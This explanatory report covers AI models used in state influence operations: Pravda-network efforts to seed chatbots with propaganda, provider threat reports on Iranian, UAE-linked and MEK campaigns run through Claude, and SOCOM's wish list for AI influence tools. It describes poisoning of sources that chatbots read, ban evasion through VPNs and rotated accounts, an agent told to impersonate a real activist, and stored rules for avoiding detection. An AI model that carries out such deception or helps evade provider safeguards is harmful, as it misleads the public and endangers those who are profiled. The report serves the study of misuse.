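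*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study published in October 2025, found much lower rates. Researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, for a total of 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited Pravda sites, but only four of those did so to support a false claim.

Almost all the citations came in reply to very specific questions on which reputable outlets had published little or nothing. The study attributes them to "data voids", gaps in reliable coverage that leave a chatbot with only poor sources. It also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

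The two explanations are compatible. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps, and the study accepts that someone may create a data void on purpose. Its results are strong evidence against the idea that Pravda has broadly changed what chatbots say about Ukraine, but they provide less evidence about whether the network can get chatbots to repeat an obscure claim that nobody has debunked.

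Tests from 2026 have given very different rates, largely because they asked about different things:

- NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint test with NewsGuard, used 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, such as the claim that Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.
- Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, tested only Claude, partly on ten pro-Kremlin claims.
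- The British think tank Demos, whose results InternetUA reported, used claims from a sanctioned organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, who also founded Wagner.
- Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, asked in three languages whether world-famous artists had criticised Armenia's prime minister, months after fake videos showed two rock singers doing so.
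- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

| Test | Answers | Share that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Ten chatbots | 34% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 416 from four chatbots | 5% |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | 20 from Claude, to ordinary users' questions | 15% |
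| NPR, July 2026 | 180 from six chatbots | About 25%, including muddled answers |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 from five models | About 17% |
| Hovhannisyan and colleagues, September 2026 | 24 from four chatbots | 46% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 128 each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | 70% and 71% |

Some of these figures are not very reliable. Claude's 15 per cent is three answers out of 20. The Armenian question was so broad that a chatbot could answer yes without drawing on the fake videos, and GDI counted contested claims as well as false ones. But the highest rate comes from the test designed to find data voids, as one would expect from the 2025 study. Wack told NPR about a working paper with a similar result, in which AI tools gave more wrong answers when dubious sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

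NPR's test also compared chatbots with a search engine. The search engine's first page offered only false information on the subject more often than chatbots failed completely. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links.

Developers can keep known propaganda out of training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other sanctioned sites from its Russian-language training text. This filtering doesn't help when a chatbot searches the live web. Marc Faddoul, who directs the research group AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that press articles exposing the Pravda sites may raise their search rankings by linking to them.

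GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites that chatbots should not use. Such a list would have to keep up with the network, which had grown to nearly 300 sites by 2026. It would also miss a Sputnik story that another website had republished without naming Sputnik.

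## Iranian, Emirati and exile operations that stored their doctrine in a model

Most of the Chinese and Russian operators gave topics, talking points or drafts to a model and kept their wider plans elsewhere. Three groups in Anthropic's September 2026 report also put their wider plans into Claude. Iranian propaganda officials had it write their manuals. An operator linked to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) loaded the same mission statement into hundreds of sessions. People working for an exiled Iranian opposition group kept its founding doctrine in the memory of a shared AI agent.

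These texts came from civilian institutions, a single operator and a political movement, so none of them is military doctrine. They are still useful evidence because a mission statement reveals what its author hoped to achieve, which a post or a speech seldom does.

### Explanatory jihad and soft war

Anthropic banned three accounts whose users worked in or for Iranian propaganda institutions. The institutions were the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which belongs to the culture ministry; the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, the province around Mashhad; and the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

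All three users tied their campaigns to *jihad al-tabyin*, or "explanatory jihad", a struggle to make things clear. Anthropic describes it as a state doctrine that makes propaganda both a religious and a strategic duty for Iranian institutions. The users also called their work a "soft war" or "cognitive warfare", meaning a non-military plan to shape opinion in Iran and abroad.

A *PLA Daily* essay proposes methods that the Chinese military may never adopt, but a religious duty gives a seminary or a cultural attaché a reason to start a campaign on their own initiative. The Iranian programme also targeted Iran's own citizens. Krewson and Clarke think a military should not try to influence the opinions of its own country's citizens.

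The culture ministry user wrote that the role of cultural attachés was "not to be the narrator, but the director". An embassy would supply the story, and someone with no visible link to Iran would tell it. The same operation produced plans for the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader and a nine-part plan for influence abroad that carried the organisation's official branding.

### The command room in Mashhad

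The Khorasan Razavi office ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. According to Anthropic, public sources confirm the roles of its commander and its strategic architect. They operated a content factory called Manjanegh ("Catapult") across several provinces. Dozens of activists took published reports from Iran's security services and repackaged them under personas with no apparent link to those services. Paid campaigns then spread this material through more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Some of the channels have ties to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC).

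Across the three operations, Claude helped write operating manuals, persona systems, early warning protocols and schedules for amplifying posts. Such documents let staff produce consistent work without asking a superior each time. For example, a persona entry might record a Lahore student's age, slang and grievances so that whoever was on duty could write as her. Anthropic thinks this planning would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. That is plausible for the paperwork, but we can't tell from the manuals whether anyone followed them.

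Claude worked in Persian, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English, and the users planned for 20 languages, but the distribution Anthropic describes was less international. Anthropic found IRGC-aligned channels carrying the content to Persian speakers on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging app, and some activity elsewhere, such as a Threads account attacking a news outlet. It rated the three operations together as Category Three on the Breakout Scale. An operation can get that rating by paying for posts in friendly channels on several platforms, even if the public shows little interest.

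The Bina operation used the authority of sources on both sides of Iran's 2026 war with the United States and Israel. It wrote messages in the official voice of an IRGC spokesperson and attributed false claims to three American research institutes, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Brookings and RAND. An institute can easily deny such a claim, but readers have to look for the original study to discover that it doesn't exist. Anthropic links the operation to a director-level official at the observatory but doesn't quote the claims or estimate how many people saw them. *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, by the security company Recorded Future, also describes Iran rapidly producing and spreading AI-generated propaganda, and warns of highly targeted operations against companies and governments.

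Other material attacked the Bahá'í, a persecuted religious minority. The users also compiled databases of foreign officials and Iranian opposition figures to target. Because Anthropic blocks access from Iran, the users disguised their location and registered with foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly told Claude where they were, their institution and their job.

### A standing order against the Muslim Brotherhood

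The operator linked to the UAE ran an AI persona named "Deadshot" on a private platform that used Claude. In hundreds of sessions, a master file gave the persona the same mission: "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". The Brotherhood is a Sunni Islamist movement founded in Egypt in 1928. Anthropic links the operation to UAE government officials with high confidence and notes that the file named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work.

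The operation had five parts:

- **Social media.** The operator funded a network of about 300 inauthentic influencer accounts.
- **A front organisation.** It copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation and published human rights reports that a state had written.
- **Testimony.** Claude wrote speeches for two people to give at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council.
- **Profiles.** The operator compiled detailed files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists.
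- **Dossiers on UN experts.** These were meant to counter special rapporteurs, independent experts who report to the UN, after they had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

An internal report called the social media network's "independence" its "greatest strategic asset". On 4 June 2026, its X accounts posted nearly identical graphics under the hashtag #SudanIslamists, which made the accounts look less independent.

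Sudan's army has been fighting a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), since April 2023. UN experts and others have accused the UAE of supporting the RSF, which the UAE denies, according to Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026). Critics of the Brotherhood say it has ties to the army, which the army denies. A campaign linking the army to the Brotherhood would therefore hurt the RSF's opponent, and discrediting the UN experts would weaken an important source of the accusations against the UAE.

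For the testimony, the operator used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation and left any mention of the UAE out of both speeches. The speakers would have sounded to diplomats like independent local witnesses.

Anthropic contradicts itself about whether anyone delivered the testimony. Its summary of trends mentions “ghost-written testimony delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session”. Its account of the case says only that delivery was the goal, and that the company cannot confirm whether the testimony or the dossiers reached their intended audiences. The case account is safer to rely on because it addresses the question directly. *Anthropic flags UAE-linked misuse of AI targeting the Muslim Brotherhood* (Sergie, 2026) also describes the testimony only as written for use at the UN. The UN broadcasts the Council's public sessions, so anyone with the drafts and the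 speakers' names could compare the drafts with what the speakers said.

*Emirados usaram IA contra especialistas da ONU sobre Sudão, diz Anthropic* (Estado de Minas, 2026) reports that the Emirati authorities did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP's request for comment. About a week earlier, the UAE had rejected a UN report alleging that it had a role in the war. *UAE calls for immediate ceasefire and civilian-led process in Sudan* (Ata, 2026) reports that the UAE denied supplying arms and said it complied fully with sanctions. The UAE made that statement before Anthropic published its report, so it isn't a response to Anthropic's findings.

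Anthropic published its findings even though MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, owns part of it. According to The Intercept (2026), the stake is probably small and brings little influence.

### Impersonating an activist

The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) is an exiled opposition group with a political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). Anthropic found that at least four people behind an influence operation that used Claude worked for NCRI media outlets. They shared an AI agent named "Viktor".

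The operators had the agent clone a real activist's personal Telegram account and read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style. They told it in Persian that it was now the activist, then used it for live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware that AI was involved. This doesn't require retraining the model, because it can imitate a style from examples in its instructions.

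Unlike the chatbots in most persuasion experiments, the agent started with trust that the activist had earned. The impersonation accounts also sent a made-up breaking news headline to more than 30 contacts at once, but nobody has reported whether they believed it.

The operation collected data from over 500 social media channels and grouped people in Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. It also analysed almost 52,000 archived messages from its conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of individuals. If Iran's security services obtained these files, they would have a list of people to question, so the operation put the people it hoped to win over at risk.

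Some of the operation's propaganda hid its source. AI-generated presenters who looked like ordinary Iranians promoted a ten-point plan by Maryam Rajavi, the NCRI's president. Instagram accounts at first avoided naming the MEK so that its material would pass for neutral news. The operation also changed the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" to "Woman, Resistance, Freedom".

Each workspace on the agent platform had long-term memory files that listed banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. One user added the MEK's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for the others. The agent could then keep producing content without a person directing each session.

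The users shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible coordination, but every workspace followed the same playbook. Anthropic considers central direction likely because it saw committee approvals and notes about the MEK's leadership, but it could not establish the extent of that control. It put the operation in Category Two because the material spread through the NCRI's own outlets and accounts that amplified them.

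### What a standing file shows a provider

A language model doesn't remember earlier sessions by itself, so the customer's software keeps the instructions in a file and sends the text to the model at the start of each new session. Anthropic's systems received that text each time.

The requests in this table are invented, but each resembles work from one of the three operations.

| Request | Ordinary explanation | What the stored text could add |
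|---|---|---|
| Shorten this speech about civilian deaths in Sudan | A charity is preparing a witness | A state wrote the speech, which must not mention the UAE |
| Summarise this politician's record on Islamist groups | A journalist is doing research | The politician is a target in a covert campaign |
| Adapt this security bulletin for readers in Pakistan | A news site wants a local version | A fake persona will publish it and hide where it came from |
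| Answer this message in my usual style | A busy person wants help | The user is impersonating the person who wrote the samples |

Someone who saw only the first column would have little reason to refuse. The stored text makes the purpose much clearer, and a mission that recurs in hundreds of sessions is hard to dismiss as a joke or an experiment.

Repeated text can also connect accounts, because an operator may keep using it after switching accounts. In another case in the report, a person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. The operator's program requested the same batch each time: 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts.

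A stored aim is weak evidence of a covert operation, though. A group that openly lobbies against the Muslim Brotherhood could store the same mission statement, and a political party could load its manifesto into its writing tools. Instructions to deceive, such as the ban on mentioning the UAE, the rules for avoiding detection and the order to pose as a real activist, are stronger evidence. The names in a file also need checking, because a contractor hoping for work might list ministers who have never heard of the project.

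A provider can also receive a file without acting on it. Claude worked under the Deadshot mission in hundreds of sessions before the ban, and Anthropic's reports on these three operations mention no refusals, although its reports on several others do. Stored instructions are most useful to a provider that reviews an account's overall activity as well as each prompt.

Operators can also keep their plans out of the model. Anthropic believes the Russian-speaking user at the radio station in Bangui did most of the planning offline. A ban may only move the work elsewhere. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says some actors switched to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards or bans hindered them. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform that Mali's government ended up running locally with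 other models. A doctrine file is even easier to move, because it is plain text that another model can read immediately.

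## What the laboratories' threat reports can and cannot show

Chinese, Russian and NATO military writers between them assume that AI has nine abilities. In documented cases, operators have at least tried to use eight of them. Nobody has shown that any of these efforts changed a population's beliefs or a commander's decision.

| Assumed ability | Seen in use? | By whom | Known reach or result |
|---|---|---|---|
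| Monitoring opinion at scale | Yes | Chinese police, state security and contractors | Daily briefings for officials |
| Profiling people and groups | Yes | Chinese, UAE-linked and exiled Iranian operators | Files on named people; no confirmed recruit |
| Bulk writing in many languages | Yes, in most cases | Almost all of them | From a few views to over 150,000 for one Rybar tweet |
| Persuasion in conversation | Rarely | The recruiter in Syria; the MEK's impersonators | Effect unknown |
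| Synthetic images, voice and video | Yes | Russian networks; the MEK | Mostly small or unpublished |
| Long-running personas run by agents | Partly | The MEK's shared agent; a Turkish firm with about 1,000 fake accounts | Nothing beyond their own outlets and accounts |
| Measuring effects and adjusting | Only views, likes and shares | The Turkish firm; Chinese police and contractors | Operators' own figures |
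| Simulating an opponent's decisions | No | Nobody | None |
| Corrupting what other AI systems read | Attempted | The Pravda network | Chatbots repeated its claims in 5 to 34 per cent of answers in two 2025 tests |

The common uses in the threat reports are translation, drafting, profiling, writing reports to superiors and office administration. These save an operator time whether or not the campaign works, which may be why they are so common. The reports contain the least evidence of abilities that would make a campaign more effective, such as learning from its results or predicting an opponent.

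### Reach and the Breakout ratings

Anthropic gave Breakout ratings to eight of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report. It placed one in Category One, three in Category Two and three in Category Three. Only the radio station in the Central African Republic reached Category Four.

The laboratories' ratings are less comparable than they look. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi fake-news operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no sign of a wider audience. In June 2025 OpenAI reported on a Philippine operation that had posted thousands of comments on TikTok and Facebook. It put the operation in Category Two because few real people had engaged with the comments. By OpenAI's standard, the Bangladeshi operation also belongs in Category Two.

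One recent case did spread widely. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated it Category Five, the highest rating it has given an operation it disrupted. Much of the activity aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some aimed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

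But an operation can spread widely for reasons unrelated to AI, and the model probably contributed little to this one's reach. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it for campaign content, though they did use it to create fake leaked documents. Their front organisation, the Social Research Center, claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, wrote much of its published research.

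### Few of the users were soldiers

Most of the identified users worked for police forces, propaganda offices, state media or private contractors. No regular military unit was the operator in any of Anthropic's nine influence cases. The closest military ties are the Russian user's link to Politology, which is Wagner's influence branch, and the channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guard that carried Iranian content. Linking one of these cases to a military doctrine therefore usually means inferring a connection from similar methods or vocabulary.

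The same report also describes users with military links doing other work. Anthropic connected one Chinese user to research institutions that included the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. That user had Claude build software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences, and at one point changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Another user drafted a proposal for an anti-torpedo system for the Chinese navy. So Anthropic can sometimes recognise military work. Its report mentions no PLA influence units, which is weak evidence that they don't use Claude for persuasion. This doesn't show what they do with Chinese models.

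Military vocabulary is poor evidence of a link to a military. The Chinese contractor whose briefings used the language of the "three warfares" could have picked it up from years of official writing. The Turkish firm, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, marketed its election platform for Malaysia as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem", but Anthropic describes it as a commercial service.

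Similar methods may also have an ordinary commercial origin. A Kenyan operator had Claude write pro-government tweets in batches of 50, with instructions to make them look spontaneous, and used the same template, word for word, to promote shops. Much of what the PLA's theorists call algorithmic cognitive warfare, such as dividing an audience into segments and testing messages on each, would be familiar to advertising agencies. To tie a case to doctrine, an investigator would need evidence such as an order, contract or payment from a military unit. GoLaxy's leaked client list, which includes the PLA's Base 311, is closer to such evidence than anything the model providers have published.

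### How an investigation runs

A model provider may see an influence operation while someone is still choosing targets and writing drafts, whereas a social media company usually discovers it after the posts are circulating. Investigators have to combine evidence from both.

Investigations start from a signal, such as a pattern flagged by the provider's automated systems or a tip from outside. A tip from OpenAI about activity by operators who had returned to ChatGPT after earlier bans led Anthropic to the Kenyan tweets. Investigators then look for related accounts through shared infrastructure, repeated instructions and working habits. Some of these links are weaker than others. Anthropic found the same commercial VPN exit in two of its Chinese police and state security cases, but many unrelated customers may also connect through that address.

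A laboratory can next search the open web for the text its model produced. Anthropic did this with LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency that used Claude to write for about 70 invented news sites. The sites looked independent, with their own names and fictitious reporters, but their domains were all registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and they shared a single hosting deployment. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

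Investigators then decide who was behind the activity and how sure they are. Anthropic linked the operation against the Muslim Brotherhood to UAE officials with high confidence, but had only low confidence that the recruiter in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. Finally, the provider bans the accounts, trains its detection systems on what it learned, and shares domains and account names with other companies. A ban may not keep an operator out, and OpenAI believes the operator of the Philippine comments tried several times to come back.

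### LKM and the missing client

Tracing the LKM sites to the agency did not reveal who paid for them. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, aimed mainly at the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. About 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 fake commenters promoted them, though most articles drew little visible response.

LKM's system sometimes rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Anthropic thinks LKM took whichever side its customers paid for, though a reader of Chinese or Russian military texts might see the rewrites as an attempt to divide society.

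The best clue to a customer is the 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, which typically supported its government. Most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts in its first few weeks were also tied to that country. Anthropic thinks one or more clients may have had an interest in the conflict with Rwanda, but it could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that any government directed the work. These articles were less than 4 per cent of the total. The rest may have served other clients, or made the sites look real and raised their search rankings.

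A government that hires such a firm can deny involvement, and the firm's staff may not know who the final customer is. The content is also an unreliable guide to who the customer is, because a contractor may promote a politician in the hope of winning business. The operators of the Malaysian platform requested a million artificial views for the prime minister's account and sought a contract with the national communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that they won it.

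### Blind spots

Companies choose to publish the cases they find interesting. Anthropic writes that its examples “aren’t typical misuse” and that they are the most notable and novel cases it found. Four of the ten cases in OpenAI's June 2025 report probably originated in China, but this doesn't mean that 40 per cent of all misuse comes from there. An outsider would need to know how many accounts the company investigated, how it selected them and how many cases of misuse it missed to estimate China's share.

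The published cases probably also overrepresent careless operators. Iranian users hid their location with VPNs but told Claude which institution they worked for. Someone who plans everything on paper and gives a model one harmless-looking paragraph at a time is much less likely to appear in a threat report.

Laboratories see little of what operators do with other models. OpenAI warned in February 2026 that operators may use several AI models at different stages. The Chinese user who built the radar-jamming software also had a model running on an internal network. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes a user, probably affiliated with the PLA, who gave surveillance footage of one person to what looked like Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic saw the request only because Moonshot had silently forwarded it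 to Claude instead of answering with its own model.

Operators who report to clients or superiors also have reasons to exaggerate. The Malaysian platform's dashboards recorded millions of views for one senior official's account, which Anthropic could not verify. The Philippine operator, a marketing company called Comm&Sense, used ChatGPT to write sales pitches about its covert campaign. It said it aimed to flood Facebook comment sections, but it posted only a few hundred of the approximately 23,000 comments under one news report.

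Some claims can be partly checked. A Chinese operation that OpenAI named "Sneer Review" wrote a performance review describing how it had set up and maintained its accounts, and the accounts' behaviour closely matched that description. One user claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI could not confirm this. OpenAI also saw the operation generate 220 comments for a TikTok video that displayed only 199, so most of the apparent discussion was probably fake.

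### What other companies publish

| Company | Reports in 2025 and 2026 | What they reveal about influence operations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February, June and October 2025; February, June, August and October 2026 | Individual cases, sample posts and Breakout ratings |
| Anthropic | Three in 2025; September 2026 | Individual cases, operators' methods and Breakout ratings |
| Google | January and November 2025; February, May, September and November 2026 | Mostly general patterns in the May 2026 edition |
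| Meta | At least two, for the first quarter of 2025 and the second half of 2026 | Accounts, adverts and followers on its platforms |

Google reports about as often as OpenAI but focuses mainly on hacking. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that operators from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia had used Google's tools to produce political satire and other material, some of it for printed posters. Google had not found this material in circulation and saw no “breakthrough capabilities”. This fits the low reach that OpenAI and Anthropic usually report. But Google doesn't describe the individual users, so outsiders can't look for the material themselves.

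The same edition describes a case that Google found on the open internet. A pro-Russian campaign, "Operation Overload", took genuine videos of journalists and added montages with what was probably a cloned voice. Google does not say which company's model produced the voice. Meta's reports are similarly limited because Meta can see a fake account's posts and adverts but usually not the prompts behind them.

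None of the cases in the opening table came from Microsoft, xAI, Mistral or a Chinese provider reporting misuse of its own model. This doesn't show that operators avoid those models, or that the companies have found nothing. Microsoft does investigate state-linked hackers, and in July 2026 it described a method of attacking hotel guests through Wi-Fi that Anthropic later found a Russian espionage group using. Unusually, xAI belongs to the same company as X, so its investigators could in principle compare prompts with posts without outside help. Mistral can't see much of its models' use because many of them are open-weight.

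Some of the most specific public evidence about state users of DeepSeek and Moonshot comes from their competitor Anthropic, which saw requests that the two companies had forwarded. One request came from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police. A count of public cases by provider therefore depends more on who investigates and publishes than on whose models operators prefer.

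### Do companies mainly expose rivals?

American AI companies have commercial and political reasons to expose China, Russia and Iran more readily than their own customers or their government's allies. OpenAI's three reports devoted to influence operations, from June, August and October 2026, covered only those three countries.

The June report, on Chinese accounts that criticised data centres, US tariffs and OpenAI itself, is the hardest to separate from the company's interests. OpenAI called data centres a foundation of American technological leadership and warned of “totalitarianism with AI characteristics”, though it also acknowledged that the debate was legitimate. OpenAI wants to build data centres, so it benefits if people associate complaints about electricity bills with Beijing. The evidence of covert Chinese accounts can be sound even if the company had a selfish reason to devote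 a report to them.

Access rules may add to the imbalance. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, and Anthropic blocks users in China and Iran. People in those countries break the rules just by logging in, and the VPNs and foreign phone numbers they use give investigators another reason to look at them. Operators in Paris or Washington don't need these workarounds to open an account.

But the companies have also named operators linked to US allies and partners. The best counterexample is that Anthropic linked UAE officials to a covert campaign, even though their government has a financial connection to Anthropic through an Abu Dhabi investment company that owns part of it. Anthropic also named businesses in France and Turkey, both NATO members, and a surveillance vendor that appears to be Israeli and Singaporean. It found no evidence against the French state, so the case of LKM, the French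 business, shows only that Anthropic was willing to name a French company. OpenAI identified Comm&Sense, whose campaign promoted the president of the Philippines, a US treaty ally.

Outsiders have confirmed parts of several cases. Investigators at All Eyes On Wagner independently identified people behind the radio station in Bangui. The tools Anthropic found closely matched the surveillance vendor's products as journalists had described them in 2023. After OpenAI exposed the International Burke Institute, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that researchers said the institute had falsely listed them as affiliates.

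This makes it unlikely that the companies are inventing cases to suit Washington. It is much weaker evidence about which cases they leave out, because outsiders can only check operations that someone has already made public. None of the operators in Anthropic's nine influence cases is a US government agency. The published reports alone don't show whether Anthropic found no such operation, didn't look for one or decided not to publish one it found.

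## The United States military as a customer for influence tools

For years the US military has wanted AI for its own influence operations. In August 2025, The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* described a request from US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which oversees much of the military's psychological operations force. SOCOM wanted AI that could “influence foreign target audiences” and “suppress dissenting arguments”.

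### What SOCOM asked for

The request belongs to a list of equipment, from cameras to directed-energy weapons, that SOCOM hopes to buy within five to seven years. For psychological operations it wants AI agents, or a team of language models with specialised roles, because it thinks its own people can't keep up with arguments on the internet. The software would have several jobs:

- collect posts, work out what is happening and reply with messages that serve the mission
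- write source material that friendly accounts can cite
- look into the profiles, networks and systems of people who try to discredit its messages, then use what it finds to influence them
- test campaigns on simulated individuals, groups and “entire societies”

The first job is close to Li Bicheng's 2019 design for automated personas. The last goes further than any documented case. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Atlantic Council, told The Intercept that officers who ask a model about a country they don't understand will probably get answers that confirm what they already believe. A simulated society has the same weakness, and planners could check its predictions only by running the campaign.

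SOCOM's interest in these tools is real. Its spokesperson confirmed that it was pursuing “cutting-edge, AI-enabled capabilities”, with human oversight and without targeting Americans. Its commander had said in 2020 that information operations would need AI, and its interest in offensive deepfakes became public in 2023. Analysts treat similar Chinese purchasing documents as good evidence of intent, and the same standard should apply to SOCOM's wish list. However, a wish list is weaker evidence than a tender with a budget. It doesn't show that anyone has built the software or that military lawyers would approve every use, and The Intercept names no supplier, price or contract.

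### From open websites to paid adverts

SOCOM began the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, a set of foreign-language news sites, around 2008. According to DiResta's *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (2026), the first sites openly acknowledged their military sponsor. Congress nominally ended the funding in 2014, but the sites seem to have continued under new names, mentioning the sponsor mostly on their "About" pages.

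Other work was covert. In August 2022 DiResta and other researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika analysed well over 100 Pentagon-linked accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed. The operators used AI-generated profile photos and front media outlets. Some posts spread wild rumours, such as one that the bodies of Afghan refugees had come back from Iran with organs missing. Hardly anyone responded to the posts. A month later the Pentagon reportedly ordered a review, partly out of concern that fake personas would damage American credibility even when their messages were true.

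In 2024, Reuters reported a more harmful campaign, in which the military had secretly tried to turn people in Asia against China's Sinovac vaccine during the pandemic. Its posts called the vaccine fake, although the World Health Organization had described it as safe and effective. The military wanted to limit China's influence in the region, but the campaign endangered civilians who were deciding whether to get vaccinated.

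The seven newest sites DiResta identified disclose that the US government pays for them but don't mention the military. General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor for the original programme, buys Google adverts for all seven. DiResta cautions that the purchases don't prove who directs the content.

One of the sites, Entorno Diario, wrote about China's role in Latin America. On X, 227 tweets from its Spanish-language account drew more than 56 million views, or about 247,000 each. Its English-language account posted similar material and averaged 18 views per tweet. DiResta infers that someone paid to promote the Spanish posts. X has no full archive of adverts to confirm this, but views fell to almost nothing whenever promotion appeared to stop.

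DiResta checked 42 of Entorno Diario's articles and found only one major factual error. The slant came from what the site chose to cover and how it connected events. About 70 per cent of 553 recovered articles mentioned China, and none seemed to portray its activities in Latin America favourably. One article linked a woman's murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital, because the ambulance had to take her to a more distant hospital.

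Readers asked Grok, X's chatbot, about 31 times to check the site's claims. In the replies DiResta reviewed, Grok assessed individual claims but never mentioned that the US government was paying for the articles. Across all seven sites, DiResta found only one user who correctly identified the funder.

This network bought its audience through ordinary advertising and did not need the software on SOCOM's list. At least one of its sites used an AI-generated newsreader on Instagram, but DiResta doesn't report that a language model wrote the articles. The network's results fit the evidence that exposure matters more than persuasiveness, but they don't show that tens of millions of views changed what anyone in Latin America thought about China.

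### What the law permits abroad

In the defence policy act for 2020, Congress affirmed that the defence secretary may conduct clandestine military operations in the information environment to defend the United States, its allies and its interests. These operations may aim to influence people outside areas of active fighting. Congress also classed them as "traditional military activities", which exempts them from the covert-action statute.

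The covert-action statute applies when the government secretly tries to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad. It requires a written finding by the president and a report to the congressional intelligence committees. A clandestine military operation can go ahead with the defence secretary's approval, and the defence committees receive quarterly briefings on such operations.

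| Activity | Treatment under US law |
|---|---|
| A military news site in Arabic that names its sponsor | Ordinary psychological operations |
| Soldiers secretly run fake personas in Manila to counter a Chinese campaign | Clandestine military operation; the president or defence secretary must authorise it |
| The CIA secretly pays a foreign newspaper to back a candidate | Covert action; the president must sign a finding |
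| Soldiers run the same fake personas to sway voters in Ohio | Forbidden |

The covert-action statute bars any covert action intended to influence American political processes, public opinion, policies or media. Clandestine military operations fall outside that statute, so the military is limited at home mainly by Pentagon policy and a separate ban on spending defence money on propaganda inside the United States. The Intercept notes that the internet makes it hard to keep propaganda meant for foreign audiences abroad. For example, an Arabic post meant for Beirut can easily reach readers in Michigan.

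None of these statutes requires a message for foreigners to be true or to name its sender. International law forbids coercive interference in another country's affairs, but governments disagree about when dishonest persuasion becomes coercion. Pentagon rules can be stricter, but the Pentagon can change them. A contract that allows every lawful use could therefore let the military use a model to write for fake personas abroad, if the right official has approved the operation. The campaign against Sinovac came after Congress passed the 2020 act, so the military could have relied on this authority to run it.

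### The dispute over “all lawful uses”

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through the software company Palantir. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that had fewer restrictions than the public version. That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the military's GenAI.mil platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow “all lawful uses”. Anthropic agreed to all except mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

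On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made the demand general policy in a memo. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reports that the department had 180 days, or until about 8 July, to put “any lawful use” language in every contract for AI services. Hegseth also told officials to use models “free from usage policy constraints” that might limit lawful military work. Tillipman reads this as covering safeguards built into a model as well as restrictions in the contract. Anthropic had both, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

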